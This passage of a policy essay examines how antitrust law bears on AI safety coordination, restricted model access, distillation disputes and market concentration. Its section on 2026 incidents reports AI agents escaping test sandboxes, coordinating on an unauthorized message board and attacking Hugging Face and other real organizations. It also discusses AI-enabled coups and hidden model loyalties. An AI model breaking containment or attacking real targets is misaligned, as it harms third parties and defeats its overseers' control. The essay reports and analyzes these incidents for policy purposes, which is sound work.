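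Review letters offer more certainty. A company describes a plan to the Justice Department, which replies by saying whether it intends to challenge the plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. In 2020 the agencies promised answers within seven days on joint projects to fight Covid-19, so they can respond quickly when they choose to. But a letter doesn't stop customers or states from suing. Review letters suit a shared test for biological weapons knowledge much better than a limit on progress, which an agency would have trouble reconciling with *Professional Engineers*. The two agencies have opened an inquiry into new guidelines for collaboration among competitors, and they could use those guidelines to explain which safety projects they consider acceptable.

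Talks under government supervision could go further if Congress authorized them. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, gives companies an antitrust defense for certain voluntary agreements on national defense. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The act is usually used to increase supplies in an emergency, so it is poorly suited to a slowdown in AI development, but legislators could copy its protections. Officials would run the meetings, keep full records and exclude any discussion of prices or customers.

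The White House accord of September 29 is much weaker. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. They promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also said that the companies would be policing each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but the steps mostly have each company police itself. This makes the accord fairly harmless to competition, but it also lets a company choose a lenient auditor and ignore the result without risking a fine.

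Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a more ambitious plan, which is to create a standards body. They were discussing it before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027 and have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting accidents, and would certify outside auditors.

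The AI companies' plan is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for US brokers. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve FINRA's rules, and brokers can appeal FINRA's penalties to the SEC. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Without that oversight, their plan lacks the feature of the FINRA system that best protects both the public and small firms.

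李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the founders don't expect to evaluate Meta or most developers of open-weight models at first, though the standards could cover them once their models are capable enough. The new body would set that threshold. Some people in the industry worry that the body will become a barrier to entry and that open-weight developers will have little say in the standards. Even if membership is voluntary, banks and insurers could start to demand certification, and a newcomer without it would then lose those customers, much as the plastic pipe manufacturer lost sales.

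The founders could reduce this risk by giving outside experts, customers and smaller developers most of the votes. A 2004 US law gives them another reason to do so. It limits a standards body's liability for its standards work to actual damages, rather than triple damages, if the body notifies the government and has open procedures, a balance of interests, due process and a way to appeal. The companies that take part don't get this protection.

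The Manhattan Institute proposes giving developers an antitrust exemption in return for releasing open-weight models. These models would replace some of the competition that the public loses through the exemption. It is hard to decide when a model should be released. One that is nearly as good as the best closed models would hold down prices but might put dangerous abilities permanently within everyone's reach, while a two-year-old model would be safe to release but would draw few customers away from the leaders. The proposal works best for models that are useful for ordinary business but add little risk, and a public agency would have to test them before release.

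The table puts the six test questions to these designs.

| Design | Harm and route | Hazard or identity | Cost to a newcomer | Who decides | Less excluding option | Appeal and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Helps developers stop attacks they haven't yet seen | Hazard, if any developer can join | Low | Each developer for itself | Technical signs instead of customers' names | Needs an appeal for refused customers |
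| Review letters | Let companies start narrow safety projects | Depends on the project | Legal fees | Justice Department or FTC, then the courts | None obvious | Agencies can change their position |
| Supervised talks | Give safety work time to catch up | Identity, if only the leaders attend | Low unless the terms bind outsiders | Officials, if they must approve the terms | Common tests without a limit on pace | Needs published records and an end date |
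| White House accord | Auditors check each company's controls | Identity of the six signatories | None | Each company | None obvious | No penalties to appeal |
| Developers' standards body | Common tests and accident reports | Not yet settled | Possibly high if customers require certification | The founders, unless outsiders get votes | Balanced voting and federal oversight | None announced |
| Exemption for open-weight releases | Depends on what the exempt companies agree | Business model | Free models to build on | Congress, then the exempt companies | Supervised talks without a general exemption | Needs tests before each release |

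A limit on the pace of development is the one form of coordination that probably can't rely on existing law. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its rivals. The legislative principles Amodei published in November are a step toward such a statute, since they include a speed limit. A law could also cover developers outside the leading group, who would have no reason to follow a private agreement.

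If Congress needs time to write the law, it could authorize supervised talks between developers in the meantime. The authorization should expire on a fixed date even if no law has passed, because developers who can already coordinate legally have less reason to want one.

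## Developers' own limits on who may use and learn from their models

A developer can restrict access to a powerful model without a law or an agreement with its rivals. It can refuse to sell access, forbid customers to build competing models, or close accounts that seem to be copying its model. These limits can keep dangerous abilities from criminals, and they can also protect the developer's business. They usually don't need a government official's approval.

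### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its Mythos Preview model openly. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to be able to fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

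That is a strong safety reason, and at first the program cost Anthropic money, since the company promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. But the program also gave Anthropic close ties to large customers, who would later pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Partners that sell security products, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, gained too, because their smaller competitors had no such model.

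Anthropic explained the program's purpose, but most organizations had no way to apply. In late April, JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic had publicly named, and European banks were still waiting for access, according to Cyprus Mail (2026). The Next Web reported that no European government had access either. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's vice chair said banks of all sizes had raised concerns about access, according to GARP, an association of risk managers. Many of these banks probably needed the model as much as JPMorgan did.

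Both Anthropic and the White House limited who could use the Mythos model. Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organizations, but the White House objected on security grounds, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials reportedly also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power, but the company disputed this in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The think tank CEPA argues that companies could blame European regulation for the restrictions and Washington could cite national security, but Europe lacked access in both cases.

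Anthropic widened access in June, adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly joined them, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) notes. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect gives access to those where the potential harm is greatest, but it also favors large organizations.

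In October Anthropic opened applications to security teams generally. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Finding flaws, analyzing malicious software, responding to attacks | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks | Organizations | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer |
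| Specialized Access | Authorized test attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Organizations | None; the US government takes part in the review |

The criteria are detailed enough for most applicants to judge their chances. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation can get Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. A new firm may have to wait, even if its staff are highly skilled. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days but describes no appeal to anyone outside the company.

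The public can now use most of the model's abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the public Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with safeguards that limit risky work. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the original prices. Competition may explain much of that drop, but Anthropic's steps since April look more like managing a danger than trying to keep its best model scarce.

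### OpenAI's vetted access

A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI promised to verify thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promises objective criteria. Still, OpenAI initially limited its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security companies, organizations and researchers. It also offered European banks GPT-5.5, which Payment Expert (2026) describes as a close replacement for Mythos, so rivalry between the two developers reduced the effect of the exclusion.

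In August OpenAI divided its Daybreak program into two tiers. Blue gives approved cyber defenders a general model with fewer safeguards, and Red adds specialized models. Many defenders had complained that AI models refused legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In a test described in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the newest Red model completed 95% of advanced requests, while the general model with Blue access completed 2%.

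OpenAI promises objective criteria but publishes less than Anthropic about how it chooses applicants. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* requires applicants to complete the form accurately and provide more information if asked, but doesn't specify which qualifications are enough. A rejected applicant would have trouble showing that the decision was unfair.

### Terms that forbid building a competitor

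OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all had terms that forbid customers to use their services to develop competing models. The best safety argument for these terms is that a competitor could copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. But the terms have covered harmless abilities as well as dangerous ones. For example, a company might break Anthropic's terms by training a small model on Claude's answers to handle customer complaints, although the only harm would be lost sales for Anthropic.

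The commercial gain is much clearer. The customers who know a model best are often the ones most able to build a rival, and the terms stop them from learning directly from its outputs. The developer also decides who counts as a competitor. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most direct access to its models for Windsurf, a coding company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. In August 2025 it cut off OpenAI for breaking its terms, but said it would still allow access for safety tests and performance comparisons. That exception matters because a developer that could keep out testers could also hide its model's faults.

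### When a supplier competes with its customers

Anthropic sells access to its models to companies such as Anysphere, whose coding tool, Cursor, competes with Anthropic's own Claude Code. Besanson models when such a supplier would give its customers worse service than it gives itself, such as slower answers or fewer features. Economists call this foreclosure when it shuts rivals out of a market.

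In the model, one supplier runs its own application and sells access to several identical rivals. It sets the price of access and the quality of service for itself and for them. The rivals then decide whether to enter, how much to invest in their applications and what to charge, and users choose among the applications. Worse service for rivals brings the supplier more users but costs it access fees, because fewer rivals enter or stay. The supplier serves itself better if

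α × m × s_U × [(1 − s_U) + s] > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side measures what the supplier gains from attracting users to its own application, where α is the share of an application's quality that depends on the supplier's service, m is the profit margin on the supplier's application, s_U is that application's market share, and s is each rival's share. The right side measures the lost access fees, where p is the price of access, ρ is the chance that a rival enters, η is the percentage by which that chance rises when service improves by 1%, and q is the quality of service that rivals receive.

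Suppose α is 0.8, m is 0.5, s_U is 0.3 and s is 0.05, so the left side is 0.09. If p is 0.16, ρ and η are both 0.5 and q is 0.6, the right side is about 0.07, and the supplier gains by serving its rivals worse. If rivals respond twice as strongly to bad service, so that η is 1, the right side is about 0.13 and the supplier no longer gains. A company that can easily switch to another developer's model is therefore less at risk of getting worse service than one that has built its product around a single model.

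Besanson accepts that restricting a stronger model can benefit the public if it prevents enough harm. The paper presumes that such a restriction is a genuine safety measure if the supplier meets three conditions:

1. It publishes its reasons in advance.
2. It admits everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and doesn't exclude competitors for commercial reasons.
3. It publishes the technical conditions for a wider release and reviews them regularly.

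Besanson judged that Anthropic met these conditions in April 2026, because it had explained its purpose, included Google and Microsoft, and committed to a broader release once it had better safeguards. That seems too generous, since Google and Microsoft are investors in Anthropic as well as competitors, and OpenAI wasn't among the named partners. European banks had to wait despite a similar need, and outsiders couldn't check when safeguards would be good enough. Anthropic came closer to meeting the second condition in October, when it published criteria and let others apply.

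One episode in August fits the model better. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company's own code-scanning product, Claude Security, began using Mythos 5 immediately, while other companies' security products would get it "soon". Claude Security gives users a list of flaws and suggested fixes without letting them direct Mythos 5. A competitor's product with the same limits would have been about as safe. The delay may only reflect the time needed to connect and check another company's product, and Anthropic now accepts applications for such products. It still accepts none for products that let customers prompt Mythos 5 themselves.

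The paper doesn't establish that any company gives its customers worse service. Besanson found no public evidence that Anthropic favored Claude Code. The model also leaves out competition among several suppliers and differences among rivals. Besanson describes the figures for individual companies as illustrations, along with the estimate that regulation would bring a net gain of $40 billion to $55 billion a year. For restricted cybersecurity models, the paper's range runs from a $5 billion loss to a $5 billion gain, which doesn't show whether the restriction helped or harmed the public.

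The company figures deserve even less weight than Besanson gives them. The paper reports a quality gap of 0.27 for Google, but its formula and values for Google can't produce a gap above about 0.08. The model also assumes that rivals pay a flat fee for access, whereas developers mostly charge by the token. They therefore lose sales when users leave a customer's application, which weakens their incentive to give that customer bad service. The trade-off between winning users and losing fees is still a useful guide to where regulators should look.

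### The dispute over distillation

A developer that distills a rival's model can use it to grade a new model's work as well as to supply training answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The average was about 700 exchanges per account, few enough for many accounts to pass as ordinary customers.

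Anthropic says it identified the developers mainly from internet addresses, technical data attached to their requests and signs of the infrastructure they used. It says the request data in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. The evidence is detailed, but it comes from a competitor, and outsiders can't check the underlying records. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that in June Anthropic also accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of.

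On September 8 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models through distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much China's AI industry depends on distillation. One sign that distillation saves time is that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

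The national-security case against distillation is that copies are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, and that hostile governments could use them for cyberattacks or surveillance. Anthropic adds that distillation helps Chinese developers make up for the chips they can't get because of export controls. The campaigns it described in February targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Copiers can collect only the answers a model gives, so safeguards that block answers to dangerous requests also limit what can be copied. But a copy that learns to write good code may also become better at hacking, and its developer may do little to prevent misuse.

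China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and that Washington is trying to suppress competition (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Beijing had already accused American companies of training on Chinese examples (The Straits Times, *China accuses US AI firms of using its data*, 2026). Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". Chinese state media published Tian's remark and the ministry's reply at length, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it, because American developers trained their own models on the work of millions of people who never gave permission.

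The two sides are partly arguing about different things. US trade-secret law allows a company to study a rival's product to learn how it was made, but treats lying to obtain a secret as improper. By the same reasoning, Anthropic has a good complaint about false accounts, but a much weaker one about someone learning from Claude's answers. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate when a developer copies its own models. It also refuses to sell access to Chinese companies, so they can't buy it honestly even for harmless work.

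Blocking distillation also affects honest customers. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and startups, because copiers often pose as them. It also shares signs of copying with other developers, a practice that the Banks-Schiff bill would protect from antitrust claims. Martindale (2026) writes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that developers may be able to stop direct copying but will struggle to stop people from buying other users' conversations. According to the Manhattan Institute, fear of distillation also helps explain why the leading developers don't publish the weights of even their older models.

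### Fairer ways to set the limits

The table puts the six test questions to the three practices.

| Practice | Harm and route | Hazard or identity | Cost to a newcomer | Who decides | Less excluding option | Appeal and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release | Gives defenders time before attackers have a similar model | Hazard, though the first partners were mostly large organizations | Security checks, and no access if refused | The developer, sometimes with the US government | Open applications from the start | Reapplication, but no outside appeal at Anthropic |
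| Terms against building competitors | May slow copying of dangerous abilities | Identity, since the terms cover harmless rivals | Loss of a useful source of training data | The developer | A ban limited to dangerous abilities | Usually only a lawsuit |
| Blocking distillation | Slows the spread of models without safeguards | Both, since the developer blocks harmless copying too | Identity checks and wrongly closed accounts | The developer | Action against fraud and dangerous copying only | Needs an outside check of the evidence |

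Published criteria would help most with restricted releases. They would work less well against distillation, because a developer that explained exactly how it detects copying would teach copiers to avoid detection. An outside reviewer could examine the developer's confidential evidence instead. If a reviewer found that a developer had denied access to 30% of the security companies that compete with its products, but only 10% of similar companies that don't, the developer would have to explain the difference or reconsider the refusals.

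A refused applicant should also get written reasons and a decision on appeal within a fixed time. The reviewer shouldn't depend on the developer for income, for the same reason that a developer shouldn't choose its own safety auditor. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing, and such a body could also hear appeals.

Besanson proposes detecting worse service by sending identical requests through the developer's own product and through the access it sells to others, then comparing speed and errors. Auditors would repeat the test for months, because a temporary shortage of chips could look like deliberate mistreatment. Regulators could also require the largest developers to give competing security products access to a new model on the same day as their own products, provided the competing products are equally safe.

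Contract terms could ban false identities and the copying of specified dangerous abilities but let customers train harmless models. Developers would then lose some sales to former customers and might respond by raising prices or revealing less of their models' reasoning.

Foreign applicants have a further problem, because the US government helps decide who gets Specialized Access and opposed the expansion that Anthropic proposed in the spring. An American reviewer might therefore be little help to a European bank. European governments could negotiate access for their banks and power companies in return for meeting the same security requirements. They could also turn to other suppliers, and Euronext reports that one adviser has already urged Britain to build relationships with AI companies in France and China.

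## Whether fewer developers would make AI safer

Most entry restrictions raise prices or reduce choice for the public. They might still be justified if a market with two or three frontier developers were much safer than one with twenty. The available models of competition give conflicting results on whether it would be, and the most serious known accidents of 2026 happened at the largest developers.

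### The case for few

The usual argument for having fewer developers is that competition pushes them to race. Vipra and Korinek warn that a developer under pressure from rivals may skimp on safety research or rush to release dangerous capabilities. A single responsible developer could wait while governments learned how to regulate the technology. A small group would also be easier to inspect, and thieves would have fewer copies of a dangerous model to steal.

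Large profits can pay for safety work, but they can also pay for bigger training runs. Vipra and Korinek point out that a few dominant firms might reach dangerous capabilities sooner than many small ones, partly because they could press chip suppliers and researchers for better terms. High prices would reduce some harms by reducing use, but they would hardly stop a well-funded criminal.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used game theory to study how a race affects caution. A simpler contest shows the main idea. Suppose N identical developers compete to build one very valuable model. Each chooses r, the chance that its model will cause a disaster if it wins. Cutting corners saves time, so a developer's chance of winning is its own r divided by the total for all developers. After a disaster, nobody gets anything. If each developer values a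 rival's safe success at a share s of its own, they all end up choosing

r = (N − v) ÷ (2N − v), where v = 1 + (N − 1) × s

| Number of developers | Risk if a rival's success is worth nothing to them (s = 0) | Risk if it is worth half as much as their own (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 20% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 44% | 29% |
| 10 | 47% | 31% |

Adding a second developer creates most of the danger. A license that cut the field from ten developers to three would lower the risk only from 47% to 40% in the first column. Ten developers who see some value in a rival's success take slightly less risk than two who see none. Armstrong and colleagues likewise found that both hostility between teams and extra teams can add to the danger.

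The zero for a single developer is too optimistic because it rests on the assumption that a developer with no rivals has no reason to hurry. A real monopolist might have impatient investors or fear a foreign government's program. The percentages are also too neat to be forecasts. Still, the pattern fits Karpf's complaint that a handful of unrestrained companies are already in an outright race. Even when a market is concentrated enough to hurt customers, competition among the remaining companies can encourage recklessness.

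### The case for many

If thousands of businesses build on one model, they all inherit its faults. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of a serious failure that would affect them all. If the hospitals are instead split evenly among ten equally reliable models with unrelated faults, the average number of hospital failures is the same, but a failure usually affects only 100 hospitals at once, and the others can take their patients. Real models share training data and methods, so their faults are partly related and the benefit is smaller.

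Vipra and Korinek also worry that tampering with a model's training data could affect every product built on it, and that a supplier could cut off its customers. A hospital with several suppliers can switch if one cuts it off. Outside researchers can compare competing models, and a developer that hides a fault may lose customers to one that doesn't. Vipra and Korinek add that a few very rich companies could more easily capture their regulators, which would weaken the inspections that are supposed to make a small group of developers safe.

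*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how competition affects spending on safety. One developer supplies an AI model to several identical firms, such as travel agencies that use it in a chatbot. The chatbot saves money but sometimes causes accidents, for example by giving a customer bad legal advice. The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies then decide how much training to add, and finally compete for customers.

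More safety training means fewer accidents, which lowers an agency's costs. Each agency aims for a total amount of safety training equal to

(β × b × A ÷ λ)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

where β measures how quickly training reduces accidents, b is the extra cost from accidents that training could prevent, A is how strongly an agency's profit depends on its costs, and λ is the price of a unit of training.

An agency with lower costs can take customers from its rivals, so competing agencies generally do more safety training than they would if they maximized their joint profit. If β is 1 and the agencies' services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), two competing agencies aim for about 15% more safety training than two that maximize joint profit, and five aim for about 53% more than five that do. But each of the five sells less, so its target is about 17% lower than if there were only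 two agencies. Adding competitors therefore doesn't always make each product safer.

The developer has a different problem. Its training benefits every agency, but it recovers only part of that benefit through fees, so it may spend too little. Tsoy also considers what changes when customers have other options:

- If several developers compete and switching is costly, fees fall but safety investment stays the same. Without any cost of switching, developers would compete away their profits and leave the market until one remained.
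- The threat of a new developer also lowers fees. The existing developer can still profit if it has enough customers to share the cost of its safety training.
- The mere availability of an open-weight model lowers fees too. However, agencies that actually use one lose the benefit of the developer's extra training and may end up with a less safe product.

These results modestly support the case for competition, but they apply only to everyday errors. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that the agencies pay for accidents. The race model, though cruder, is a better guide to catastrophes.

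### What went wrong in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off their usual safeguards to measure their full abilities and confined them to sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on these tasks broke through the company's internal software server, reached the internet and searched for the answers by attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

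OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organization METR and one from Redwood Research, work on its premises for six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the researchers found about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board.

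OpenAI missed chances to stop this earlier, so even the richest companies can evidently lose track of their own agents. One of its teams noticed an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a server outage in early July didn't understand what was happening. They rebuilt the server and resumed testing, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, three days before OpenAI's own security alert.

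Hugging Face's defense against the attack is an argument for having a variety of suppliers. Its staff first tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company then used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help examine more than 17,000 recorded events. The programmer Willison (2026) considers this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts security. However, Hugging Face doesn't oppose safeguards on closed models, and a better way to vet defenders might have solved the same problem.

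OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three real organizations. The two that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An older model, Opus 4.7, kept attacking a company after recognizing that the target was real, while the newest of the three models stopped. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, in records that its first review had missed.

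Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a security test involving the testing company Irregular. Google confirmed this in September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, although Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) adds that similar breaches occurred in tests Irregular ran for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The four competing developers shared a weak point because they relied on the same small group of specialists. A rule that requires every model to go through one approved tester could create the same problem.

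Public testers have had incidents too. The UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations, according to Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards, and it found no clear sign of similar behavior outside tests.

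A rule that covered only small or open-weight developers would have prevented none of these incidents. Requiring a license to release models would not have prevented the worst one either, because the model that drove it was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Governments that want to prevent similar incidents need rules for how the largest developers train and test models internally.

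The incidents don't show that small developers are safer. Until recently, few of them had models capable of such attacks, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to become capable soon. Large developers also run more tests and keep more records. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report alongside the outside researchers' 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A developer that never reviews its test runs will have no incidents to disclose, so judging developers by how many incidents they disclose would penalize those that review their runs most carefully.

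It is also unclear how much competition contributed. OpenAI resumed testing within days of the outage, and it said that its stricter controls after the attack came "at the cost of research velocity" (OpenAI, 2026). A company in less of a hurry might have adopted them sooner. But a monopolist could make the same mistakes, and it would have no competitors whose disclosures could prompt it to check its records.

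### The danger of a seizure of power

A company or government that alone controlled the most capable AI might use it to take power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought. In the past, anyone planning a coup needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and some of them could refuse. Replacing these people with AI could remove that obstacle.

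Davidson and colleagues identify three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone inside a developer could give models a secret loyalty, which the models might pass on to the successors they help build. Or a small group could have exclusive access to abilities such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning, and use them before anyone else could respond.

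The third route provides the most direct argument against concentration, since no group can have exclusive access if several independent developers have equally good models. Competition offers less protection against the other two. A government could order every developer to supply obedient systems, and one model with a secret loyalty could be enough if the whole army used it. Davidson and colleagues therefore also recommend rules against using AI to seize power and audits that look for hidden loyalties.

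Such audits need more access to a model than customers get. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only use the model as a customer would failed. The objective was much simpler than a plot to take power, so a real plot could be harder to find.

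Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, and the research doesn't establish how likely one is. The safest number of developers depends on that likelihood. Suppose each developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe by accident, and the yearly chance that someone uses AI to seize power is 8% with one developer, 2% with two and 1% with five. The combined yearly risk is then about 9% with one developer, 4% with two and 6% with five. If the chance of a seizure were 0.5% regardless of the number of developers, one developer would be safest. Anyone who wants the government to choose the number needs good evidence about both dangers, but there is little about either.

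### Reducing the danger without choosing winners

Vipra and Korinek recommend that governments keep the market open to newcomers and hold the leading developers to high safety standards. This would leave the number of developers to the market, as several other proposals would.

Liability makes carelessness expensive for every developer. If the winner in the race model has to pay damages as large as the prize after a disaster, the risk in the table's first column falls by half, from 33% to 17% with two developers and from 47% to 24% with ten. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes letting courts award extra damages for a near miss, to reflect the much larger disaster the developer risked. The attack on Hugging Face did little lasting damage, so ordinary compensation for it would be too small to change behavior.

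In Tsoy's model, the effect of such a law depends on whether it creates new liability. If legislators merely move existing liability from the agencies to the developer, the developer raises its fees and safety spending stays the same. New liability increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, the law mainly makes the business less profitable, and safety spending may fall.

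Governments can also pay for defenses, such as faster vaccine production, better air filters and more secure software. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has called since 2023 for speeding up technologies that favor defenders. Such defenses protect people whichever developer's model an attacker uses, without keeping any developer out of the market. But some defenses take years to build.

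Duties that applied only to the largest firms would cover the developers involved in the 2026 incidents without burdening newcomers. METR wants independent investigators to examine the causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what they would need, including the ability to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. That is more work than three people can do in six days. A law could give investigators these powers after any serious incident at a large developer, much as air accident investigators can examine a wreck without the airline's permission.

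The main objection is that some disasters leave no time for lawsuits or investigations. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A $300 billion judgment would exceed seven years of OpenAI's revenue at its recent rate. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the July attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

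That is a good reason to require secure sandboxes, constant monitoring and outside tests before a developer runs its most capable models, even internally. It is a weaker reason to limit the number of developers, because the same requirements can apply to anyone who builds such a model. If a model would be too dangerous even with all these safeguards, the leading companies shouldn't run it either.
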